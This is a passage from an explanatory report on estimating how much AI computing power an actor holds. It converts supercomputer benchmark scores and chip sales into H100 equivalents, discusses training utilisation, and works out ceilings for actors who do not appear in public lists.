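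HPL and HPCG give a reasonable range for an actor that runs physical simulations. According to Dongarra, a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine ran at 24.44 petaFLOP/s. That is about 1.1% of the 64-bit peak of the 18,432 nodes it used, close to the HPCG end of the range. A prediction based on HPL would have been about 70 times too high. HPL-MxP is a better guide to AI training, which is mostly low-precision matrix multiplication. None of the three benchmarks is much use for estimating how fast an attacker could search for a cipher key, because testing a key doesn't involve floating-point arithmetic. That estimate requires a measurement in keys per second.

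### Converting TOP500 scores to H100e

A TOP500 score measures sustained performance at 64 bits, whereas an H100e total measures theoretical peak at 8 bits, so dividing a TOP500 score by the H100's 8-bit peak gives a meaningless answer. For example, dividing LineShine's HPL score by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second gives about 1,100 H100e, roughly a twentieth of the correct figure.

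The conversion has to start from the specification of the processors. Dongarra gives the 8-bit peak of a LineShine node as 1,920 trillion operations per second, so the nodes used for HPL are equivalent to

22,680 × 1,920 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 22,000 H100e.

The machine's exact size is unclear. Lockwood infers from a diagram of its network that it has 23,552 nodes, which would make 22,900 H100e. Dongarra's total of 40.2 × 10^18 operations per second works out to 20,300 H100e. A range of 20,000 to 23,000 H100e covers both estimates.

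LineShine's 8-bit rate is for whole numbers, however, and Dongarra doesn't list an 8-bit floating-point format among those its processors support. AI developers who train at 8 bits generally use floating-point numbers, so on LineShine they would probably have to use 16 bits for most of the work. The number of H100s with the same theoretical peak changes a good deal with the precision:

| Precision | LineShine's theoretical peak (exaFLOP/s, or operations per second for 8-bit) | H100s with the same peak |
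|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.74 | 41,000 |
| 16-bit | 10.9 | 11,000 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 43.5 | 22,000 |

Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the TOP500, is a useful comparison because it uses H100s. Its listed core count matches 1,800 servers with eight H100s each, or 14,400 GPUs in total. LineShine's HPL score is almost four times Eagle's, but Eagle's theoretical peak at 16 bits is about 30% higher than LineShine's.

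Converting H100e to 64-bit performance requires knowing which chips a fleet contains. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports an Epoch AI figure of 2.12 million H100e for the two largest AI data centres known in November 2026. If these were all H100s, their 64-bit peak would be about 142 exaFLOP/s. If they were all GB300s, which have very little 64-bit hardware, it would be about 1.2 exaFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives a combined HPL score of 19.57 exaFLOP/s for the 500 machines on the November list. The two data centres could therefore have far more computing power for AI than the entire TOP500 and still be slower at 64-bit simulation than LineShine alone.

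### Utilisation in AI training

AI developers can measure utilisation on the training program itself. They count how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the system processes per second and multiply by the operations that each token requires:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ theoretical peak.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the operations needed to train a model at about six per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Processing the token takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Relating each token to the others in the text adds further operations, which increase with the length of the text.

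Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward an estimate of training compute. Beam, a model from the US company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's initial training data as 23.8 trillion tokens. Without the term for text length, the estimate is 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 501 billion parameters would have made the estimate about 21 times as high.

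Reported utilisation varies widely. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%, but Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam's initial training while it was running steadily, and an average of 18% including time lost to restarts. Utilisation was lower with long texts, at 13.7% and 7.7%.

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found an average utilisation of about 20% over two weeks of training on a group of large clusters at NVIDIA, where they work. They consider 35–50% healthy. Utilisation data were available for only about a fifth of the workloads at the time, so the average across all workloads may have been different. Still, the result suggests that an estimator shouldn't assume 40% for a whole fleet just because well-tuned jobs reach it.

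Even a developer's own figure can be wrong. One job in the NVIDIA study reported 54% utilisation on 288 chips, apparently among the best in the fleet. Pedersen and colleagues checked it with counters built into the chips, which record how much of the time the matrix circuits are busy, and found that the true figure was about 26%. The training software had miscounted the operations the model needed. An outsider who sees only the reported figure cannot make this check, so an unusually high value deserves some suspicion.

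Utilisation also tends to fall as a job spreads over more chips, because the chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates a communication overhead of 10–15% for one common method of sharing a model across 64 chips. Splitting the model into four successive stages can leave chips idle for another 15–25% of the time. On a 512-chip cluster, scattering a job across distant servers can make it two to three times slower.

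The percentage is also meaningless unless the reader knows which precision's peak was used to calculate it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the precision that the program runs in. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) instead divides the speed of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, and points out that the result can exceed 100%. Someone who multiplied the 4-bit peak by that percentage would greatly overestimate the training speed.

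Moving from 16 bits to 8 doubles an H100's theoretical peak but doesn't usually double the speed of training. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on consumer graphics chips, found a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models. The lower precision speeds up matrix multiplication, but other parts of the program take as long as before. If a job had 40% utilisation at 16 bits and became 50% faster at 8, its utilisation would fall to 30% of the 8-bit peak. Data-centre chips may gain more or less than 50%, but an estimator who assumes the same utilisation at both precisions will probably overestimate the useful computing power at 8 bits.

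### The operations in a 90-day training run

To turn a fleet into the total size of a training run, the estimator multiplies its theoretical peak by utilisation and time:

total operations = H100e × peak per H100e × utilisation × seconds.

The peak per H100e is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and, for chips whose 16-bit rate is half their 8-bit rate, 989 trillion at 16 bits. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent, holds about 300,000 H100e, and 90 days is 7.78 million seconds. If Anthropic used the whole site for one run, the totals would be:

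| Utilisation | 16-bit training (FLOP) | 8-bit training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (theoretical peak) | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^27 |
| 40% | 9.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 20% | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, although the hardware and the length of the run are the same. An error of half a percentage point in the number of chips would hardly matter by comparison. If 16-bit training ran at 40% utilisation and 8-bit training was 50% faster, as in *LLMQ*, the 8-bit total would be 1.4 × 10^27, below the 1.8 × 10^27 in the table. For a run measured in calendar days, the utilisation figure should also account for interruptions, so Beam's average of 18% is more suitable than its steady 21%.

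An upper bound should use the theoretical peak at the lowest precision the actor could plausibly train with. For 8-bit training on Colossus 1, this is 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the actor could train at 4 bits, the bound would be higher, because the newest chips are faster at 4 bits than at 8. A best estimate should use a realistic utilisation. This can make a large difference to when a regulator should expect a model to be ready. At 16 bits and 20% utilisation, a thousand H100s would take almost 600 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, ten times as long as at their 8-bit peak.

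### Limits of the H100e, and what MLPerf adds

Fleets with the same H100e total can differ in useful work partly because, as Epoch AI notes, chips vary in memory size, memory speed and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the H100e conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less reliable for running a finished model for users, which often depends more on how fast the chips can read from memory.

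An H100e total also leaves out the network. A hundred thousand H100e on one fast network can train a large model together, while the same number scattered over small sites may be useful only for separate jobs. Software can matter just as much, and improving it doesn't change the H100e total. Dongarra reports that new code for LineShine made attention, one of the main calculations in language models, 13.6 times faster on average than the best previous code. The gain for a complete training run would be smaller, since attention is only part of the work.

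MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. This captures some of what the H100e leaves out, because slow memory, a poor network or inefficient software all lengthen training time. The target also guards against speed gained at the expense of model quality, since a system that processes tokens quickly at very low precision still has to reach it.

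In the June 2026 results, GB300 systems trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The two chips have about the same 8-bit peak, so they are nearly equal when measured in H100e. The GB300 is faster at 4 bits and has more memory, which probably explains much of the difference. An estimator who knows that a fleet consists of GB300s could assume that it trains models faster than a fleet of GB200s would, but the average gain is probably smaller than 1.6 times, which is the best result the manufacturer chose to report.

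MLPerf times are useful for comparing systems on the same task, but they do not show how long it takes to train a complete model. NVIDIA reports that 8,192 GB200s finished the test for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in 7.07 minutes. Even if every chip performed 10^16 operations per second, roughly its 4-bit peak, the total would be only 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a ninth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a model less than half the size, so the test must cover only a small part of the full training. An estimate for a complete run still has to come from the number of operations and a realistic utilisation.

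Companies choose which systems to enter in MLPerf and can tune them for each test. A good result therefore shows what the hardware can do when experts tune it, and an actor's everyday work will probably run more slowly. For a chip that nobody has entered, the estimator has to rely on its specification and whatever its users have published.

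## Comparing an actor with the largest known machines

An estimator who doesn't know an actor's budget or chip purchases can start from the largest machine known to exist at the date in question. The estimator converts its computing power to the unit that suits the actor's work, then asks whether the actor had the money, chips and electricity to match or exceed it.

The largest known machine for AI training in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the site later called Colossus 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists it as having 200,000 H100s and H200s, with hardware that cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so Colossus amounted to 200,000 H100e. A large technology company could have matched Colossus if it could get the chips. A government laboratory with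 $600 million, roughly what Frontier and El Capitan each cost, could have paid for about a twelfth of it, or 17,000 H100e.

Scaling by cost is only approximate. El Capitan cost about 9% as much as Colossus, but Pilz and colleagues put its computing power at 22% of Colossus's. National laboratories often get large discounts on chips, and the $7 billion is an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three.

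The size of the largest known machine is a lower bound on the largest machine that could have been built anywhere by that date. If xAI's Colossus was running in March 2025, somebody could assemble 200,000 H100e on one site by then. A larger, unreported machine may have existed, so the figure is not an upper bound. Among individual actors, it is a lower bound only for xAI, because others may have lacked the money or the chips.

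The top score on the TOP500 list can be too low to serve as a ceiling. El Capitan led the list with 1.809 exaFLOP/s on HPL until June 2026, when LineShine, which TOP500 called "previously unlisted", entered with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. Just before then, an estimate that used El Capitan's score as the limit for a single machine would have been 18% too low.

Which machine counts as the largest also depends on the unit. In November 2026, LineShine had the highest 64-bit score on the TOP500 but was far from the largest known machine for AI. The two largest known AI sites were Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, and Stargate Abilene, which serves OpenAI from Texas. Together they had 2.12 million H100e, according to an Epoch AI figure reported by ITPro, so the larger had at least 1.06 million, or about 48 times LineShine's 22,000.

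### How owners get onto the TOP500

The TOP500 began in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It now comes out every June and November. Entry is voluntary and requires only one successful HPL run, whose score can carry over from one edition to the next.

The organisers sometimes inspect a machine in person. The Indian Express' *China Takes Supercomputer Crown From U.S. for First Time Since 2017* reports that one of them, Jack Dongarra, had recently inspected LineShine. A visit can support a score its owner submitted, but it can't reveal machines whose owners submit nothing.

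The November 2026 edition had an unchanged top ten and 27 new systems, the fewest on record according to TOP500 (2026). The most powerful newcomer, South Korea's Hangang, scored 342.6 petaFLOP/s and ranked 12th. Tom's Hardware reported that the combined score of all 500 machines rose 4.4% in six months. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 US systems and 18 Chinese ones.

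ITPro attributes the TOP500 list's low turnover to the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard for other buyers to get. The list does not include all large machines, so its low turnover does not mean that the world has almost stopped building them. ITPro quotes TOP500's statement that five US hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, yet Microsoft's Eagle is the only hyperscaler machine in the list's top ten.

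A single submission can change the list's total considerably. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the combined score rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaFLOP/s, and LineShine alone accounted for 2.2 of the 3.75 exaFLOP/s added. More than half of the increase therefore came from one owner's decision to submit, so the change in the total is a poor measure of how much computing capacity was built worldwide in that period.

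### Why most AI clusters never appear

Running HPL takes a machine and its engineers away from work that earns money. At $2 per H100-hour, a 4.5-hour run like LineShine's would use $1.8 million of computing time on 200,000 H100s, not counting preparation and failed attempts. A large AI company could afford this but would gain little from it.

Pilz and colleagues add that companies often want to keep competitors uncertain about the number and size of their large machines. Some instead publish promotional posts about a particular system, which lets them choose what to disclose. Andrew Rohl, director of Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, gives a similar explanation in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking* (Liu, 2026). He said that many of the most powerful AI systems, and supercomputers at top defence facilities, stay off the list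 for reasons of sensitivity or economics. Some defence machines do appear, including El Capitan, which the US government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. Chinese owners had their own reasons for staying off the list, including the risk of US sanctions.

HPL also understates an AI machine's capacity for AI work. Eagle scores only 27% higher than Japan's Fugaku on HPL, but Pilz and colleagues put its peak 8-bit performance at almost seven times Fugaku's. A company could spend billions of dollars on the newest AI chips, some of which have very little 64-bit hardware, and still get an unimpressive HPL score.

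### A wider count of AI supercomputers

To get around these omissions, Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of 501 AI supercomputers from January 2019 to February 2025. They included a system if its AI chips were on one campus and it began operating with at least 1% of the leading machine's computing power. They ran Google searches for successive 12-day periods, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from over 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand. They also took machines from the TOP500, calculating chip counts from the listed number of cores.

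Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They checked this by comparing the chips in their operating systems with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced:

| Chip | Estimated production | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
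| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia H20, for sale in China | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 3% |
| All types, including others | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

The percentages in the table come from dividing the rounded figures. For the H100 and H200, Pilz and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 20–37%. Coverage is much better for chips that Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers than for Google's. Pilz and colleagues suggest this is because sellers have a reason to publicise successful projects. Google used its TPUs in its own data centres and had less reason to describe them.

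This check counts every chip equally, although an H100 does far more operations per second than an A100. A rough check in H100e gives a similar answer. The dataset's systems operating in the United States, China and the European Union in March 2025 total about 1 million H100e, and AI 2027's projection implies a world stock of about 10 million at that date. Both totals are imprecise, but coverage of around 10% looks reasonable.

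Three other comparisons gave roughly the same or somewhat higher coverage. The dataset contained about 15% of the chips that public reports attributed to eight large companies, and 10–20% of China's 16-bit computing power as estimated by the market research firm IDC. Pilz and colleagues found a plausible machine for only about half of the 25 largest known AI training runs. The dataset was therefore missing even some of the most important machines in the world, which is a good reason to doubt that the largest known machine is the largest that exists.

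Dividing a total in the dataset by its coverage gives a rough estimate of the true total. The dataset has 850,000 H100e in the United States, so coverage of 10–20% implies a true figure of 4.3 to 8.5 million. This correction doesn't work for individual companies, because coverage varies too much between them. The dataset has 149,000 of Meta's H100s, and dividing by 15% would give almost a million, but Meta reportedly owned 350,000 at the end of 2024. For the Chinese company ByteDance, the same method would give about 53,000 chips instead of the reported 310,000.

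The dataset is more reliable on who owns the machines. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power it covers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Pilz and colleagues think the real shift may have been even larger, since companies disclose less than public owners do. Public supercomputers were a fairly good guide to the largest AI machines in 2019, when the leading one was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but by 2025 they no longer were.

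### Comparing machines by power

When an owner publishes neither a benchmark score nor a chip count, estimating a machine's electrical power may be the only way to judge its size. TOP500 lists LineShine at 42.2 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, 22 times LineShine's power.

These figures are not quite comparable. As Pilz and colleagues explain, the TOP500 lists average power during the benchmark, whereas a data centre's capacity is a maximum. They multiply the listed power by 1.5 to estimate the peak, then by a factor for cooling and other building loads (1.10 for 2025). On that basis, LineShine would need about 70 megawatts, and Colossus 2's capacity would be about 14 times that.

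The difference in power shows that Colossus 2 is a much larger installation and that an actor with only 70 megawatts could not run it. It doesn't show how much faster Colossus 2 is, because machines differ in how much computing they do per megawatt. Aurora and Germany's JUPITER Booster both score about 1 exaFLOP/s on HPL, but Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts and JUPITER draws 15.8. El Capitan draws 30% less power than LineShine but scores more than twice as high on HPL-MxP.

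Power is an even weaker guide when the machines contain very different hardware. The larger of Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene has at least 48 times LineShine's computing power in H100e, but the ratio in electrical power is only 14. A building's owner also may not have installed enough chips to use its full power capacity.

### Would LineShine make the top five?

Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, said that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers entered their machines. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Stephen Nellis, 2026) quoted him on the day LineShine took first place.

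The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* later repeated the remark. It also stated that the vast clusters of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google stay off the list entirely, which overstates Microsoft's absence because its Eagle system was in seventh place. Reuters had written only that most such companies choose not to compete.

Goodrich gave no figures in the Reuters report. Reuters cited the finding by Pilz and colleagues that Colossus was probably more powerful than El Capitan, but that finding compared 16-bit performance, not 64-bit. Goodrich would be right about the TOP500 itself only if at least five unlisted machines could exceed 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL.

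Scores already on the list give an estimate of how many chips it would take to match LineShine. Eagle's 14,400 H100s reached 561.2 petaFLOP/s, or 39 trillion operations per second each, and at that rate it would take about 56,400 H100s. SoftBank's CHIE-4 scored 135.4 petaFLOP/s, and its core count matches 4,088 B200s, so it would take about 66,400 B200s. Each chip would probably contribute somewhat less in a larger machine. Still, at Eagle's rate, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in 2024 would score about 3.9 exaFLOP/s, and Colossus as it was in March 2025 would score about 7.8.

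These are two strong candidates, although xAI is not usually considered a hyperscaler. To find more, an estimator can use Epoch AI's total for November 2026, reported by ITPro, of 15.8 million H100e at 96 sites. Excluding the two largest, the sites average about 146,000 H100e. None of these 94 can have more than 1.06 million, half the combined total of the two largest, so at least nine must have more than 56,400 for the overall total to reach 15.8 million.

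Goodrich's claim would be correct by a wide margin if those nine sites used H100s, but they may contain other chips. A site of 146,000 H100e would score about 5.7 exaFLOP/s with H100s and about 2.1 with B200s, which is just below LineShine. With GB300s, even its theoretical peak would be less than 0.1 exaFLOP/s. Google's TPUs would probably also score poorly because they are designed for AI. The claim is therefore plausible for HPL but unproven, and it will become less likely to hold as companies replace H100s with chips that have less 64-bit hardware.

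For AI work, Goodrich is almost certainly right. LineShine is already fourth on HPL-MxP, so two more machines ahead of it would push it out of the top five. SoftBank's CHIE-4 scored 3.3 exaFLOP/s on that benchmark, and at the same performance per GPU, about 9,800 B200s could match LineShine's 7.92 exaFLOP/s. If SoftBank used 8-bit numbers, which the rules no longer allow, it might take closer to 20,000. Either would be a small cluster for a hyperscaler in 2026.

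### Errors in using lists of machines

The most common error is to assume that a list of known machines is complete. Apple had no machines in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, although public reports of its server purchases implied about 180,000 H100s by the end of 2024. An actor may be missing from a list only because it published nothing. Comparing the list with chip sales, as Pilz and colleagues did, can reveal how much computing power the list omits.

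Another error is to treat one machine as all of an actor's computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Microsoft owned 475,000 to 855,000 H100s at the end of 2024, while its Eagle machine had 14,400. An estimate of Microsoft's computing power based on Eagle alone would have been too low by a factor of at least 33.

An estimate can also be too high if an announcement combines several sites and a reader takes the total for one machine. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese computing zones sometimes report their capacity this way, and excluded 36 entries from their analysis because the chips were, or might have been, spread over several sites. To check for this error, an estimator needs to know where the chips are and whether a fast network connects them.

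Counting planned capacity as running can be just as misleading. Pilz and colleagues excluded 113 systems that were still only planned in March 2025. These would have contained about 920,000 H100s, and all the systems they had found already running contained 830,000 H100s and H200s, so including the planned systems would have more than doubled the total. An estimator should look for evidence that a machine was working by the date in question, such as a benchmark result or a model trained on it. Announcement dates are less reliable, because some owners announce a system before it is available and others wait until months after it has started running.

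## Counting chips and tracing their owners

Lists of known machines omit any whose owners keep quiet about them, but the chips inside those machines still came from a manufacturer. The number of chips in existence therefore limits every actor, including one that has published nothing:

maximum ≤ all chips made − chips that others demonstrably hold,

with both quantities in H100e.

The number of chips produced sets the firmest upper bound for actors in general. A limit based on spending is too low if the actor pays less than the estimator assumed, and one based on electricity is too low if the actor's chips are unusually efficient, but no actor can use more chips than have been made. Production is also easier to count than machines, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them report their revenue to shareholders.

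The bound covers only the kinds of chip the estimator has counted. A count of AI chips would miss a machine like EFF's DES cracker, whose 1,536 chips could only search for keys.

Epoch AI publishes a detailed count of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. A second dataset divides most of these chips among their owners.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power but doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for "compute", which covers AI chips and servers but not networking equipment. It deducts a few percent for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price:

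chips of one model = hardware revenue × model's share ÷ average price.

In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, for example, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 3% of that was software and cloud services, hardware brought in $99.2 billion. About 13% came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, and about $11 billion came from the first Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The calculation below assigns the rest to the H100 and H200, which make up the Hopper generation, and uses the middle of Epoch AI's price range for each model.

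| Chips | Revenue | Price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.74 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| All | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.57 million |

An estimator who knew only the number of chips sold could easily misjudge their total computing power, which depends a good deal on the mix of models. H20s were about a quarter of the chips but less than 5% of the computing power, while Blackwell chips brought in 11% of the revenue and supplied 21% of the computing power.

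Prices are harder to establish than revenue. For Hopper chips sold in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, which would change the first row of the table to between 2.4 and 3.0 million chips. To combine many uncertainties like this one, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its range. The middle result becomes the estimate, and the results between the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% range.

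In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that allow a rare check on outside estimates. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI's model, which uses revenue and reported prices, gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. With each Blackwell chip counted as 2.5 H100e, the model's combined total was about 7% too low. That is a good result for this kind of estimate, although the Blackwell figure alone was 15% too low.

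Google's TPUs need a different method, because Google used them itself or rented them out and they had no market price. Broadcom, which oversees their production, sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, based on Broadcom's revenue from custom chips and analysts' estimates of Google's share. It works out the price from the production cost and Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after that cost:

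price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin).

If a TPUv7 cost $5,000 to make and Broadcom's margin was 60%, Google would pay $12,500. At a 50% margin it would pay $10,000, and the same spending would buy 25% more chips. Epoch AI considers any margin from 50% to 65% plausible, so the number of TPUs is less certain than the number of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI originally estimated from satellite images and other evidence about Amazon's data centres that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate the next month. The original estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number, an excess of about 0.7 million H100e. Epoch AI had already described Trainium as the part of its chip count it was least sure of.

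### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia doesn't publish how much each customer buys, but it does report the share of revenue that comes from groups of customers. For the quarter ending in January 2025, it said large cloud providers accounted for about 50% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and excludes Meta because it doesn't rent out computing.

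To estimate individual companies' shares, Epoch AI combined figures from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. By these estimates, Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, and Meta for about 9.5%. Total revenue includes products such as gaming chips, which Epoch AI assumed these companies did not buy. Data-centre products made up 88% of the total, so dividing by 0.88 gives the companies' shares of data-centre revenue, about 21% and 11%.

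A share of revenue can then be converted into a number of chips. In the example above, Meta's 11% of $99.2 billion is $10.9 billion. US companies had no reason to buy H20s, so this money would have been spent on the other chips, which brought in $86.3 billion. Meta would therefore have bought 12.6% of them, or about 340,000 Hopper and 37,000 Blackwell chips. Together these equal 430,000 H100e.

Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If they make up half the market and receive a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

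(1 − 0.5d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. Epoch AI uses a discount of 5–10% reported by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which gives a factor of 1.03 to 1.06. The estimate for Meta rises to about 450,000 H100e.

In January 2024, Meta said it intended to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, almost exactly the number calculated here before the discount. This supports the result but doesn't prove it, because Meta never confirmed that it had bought the chips.

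Meta's share for 2025 was harder to estimate because the analysts' published figures stopped in January of that year. Epoch AI first kept the share at 11% and compared the implied purchases with Meta's capital spending. On that assumption, the proportion of that spending going to Nvidia fell during 2025, which looked wrong because total spending was rising fast, presumably due to AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%, which made the proportion grow slightly.

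Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $200 billion in 2025, so the extra two percentage points represent about $4 billion of purchases. The argument for adding them is reasonable but not strong, because a company that constructs buildings a year before it fills them could spend a smaller proportion on chips for a while, even if all the construction is for AI. Epoch AI also built a rough model that estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, which gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Meta's true share could easily have been either 11% or 13%.

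The estimated shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for individual companies also have to agree with the combined share Nvidia reported. The analysts' figures gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google a combined 37% in 2024, and Oracle probably had less than 8%, so the four cloud providers totalled less than 45%. Nvidia put them at about 50% for most of 2025. Epoch AI raised Amazon and Google from 8% to about 9% each for the year and gave Oracle 7–8%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said the five companies including Meta accounted for slightly over 50%, so Epoch AI scaled all five shares down to a total of 53%. Because of these adjustments, the total for the group is more reliable than the figure for any one company.

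Some owners' chip holdings are easier to estimate without Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI estimates those of xAI and CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI computing, mainly from the capacity of their data centres. It assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Google can no longer be assigned every TPU in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom and may receive 10–20% of that year's production.

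### World totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales worldwide at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that time, Nvidia had reported revenue only through October 2025. Later estimates put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, an increase of around 4 million in three months.

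Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (June 2026) puts global capacity at 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026. Since this is almost the same as the total sold by the end of December, it is probably an estimate of chips in operation, allowing about three months for installation.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In November it estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

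The five US hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They own only about 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips. Their overall share is higher mainly because of Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s.

An earlier summary by Epoch AI put the five companies' share of the world total at about two-thirds. A mistake in the data probably explains the difference. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100e. Correcting the total from 21 million to about 20 million raises a two-thirds share to about 70%.

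### The most that an unlisted actor could hold

An estimator can use these figures to work out a ceiling for an actor that Epoch AI doesn't list. The last row of the next table is 20 million H100e minus the other rows.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
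| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% |

An unlisted actor that neither rented nor seized other companies' chips could therefore have had at most about 3.4 million H100e. Any single actor probably had much less, because Epoch AI says this group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own AI systems, and scientific laboratories. One member, Tesla, has disclosed 120,000 H100e. An estimator can subtract each confirmed holding from the total to get a lower maximum for the remaining actors.

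The ceiling also depends on the world total, which could be wrong. Suppose the industry had sold 25 million H100e. Subtracting the listed owners' 16.6 million would leave 8.4 million for everyone else. But if the total was wrong because of an error in Nvidia's average price, the estimates for most of the listed owners would change too. If all the shares in the table stayed the same, the remainder would be only about 4.3 million. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about comparing two companies' ranges, since both depend on the same estimate of Nvidia's sales. Subtracting the owners' shares of the total, rather than their estimated chip counts, therefore gives a better central estimate. For a strict upper bound, the only holdings to subtract are those backed by independent evidence, such as a company's own disclosure or a data centre of known size.

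### An older estimate for all GPUs and TPUs

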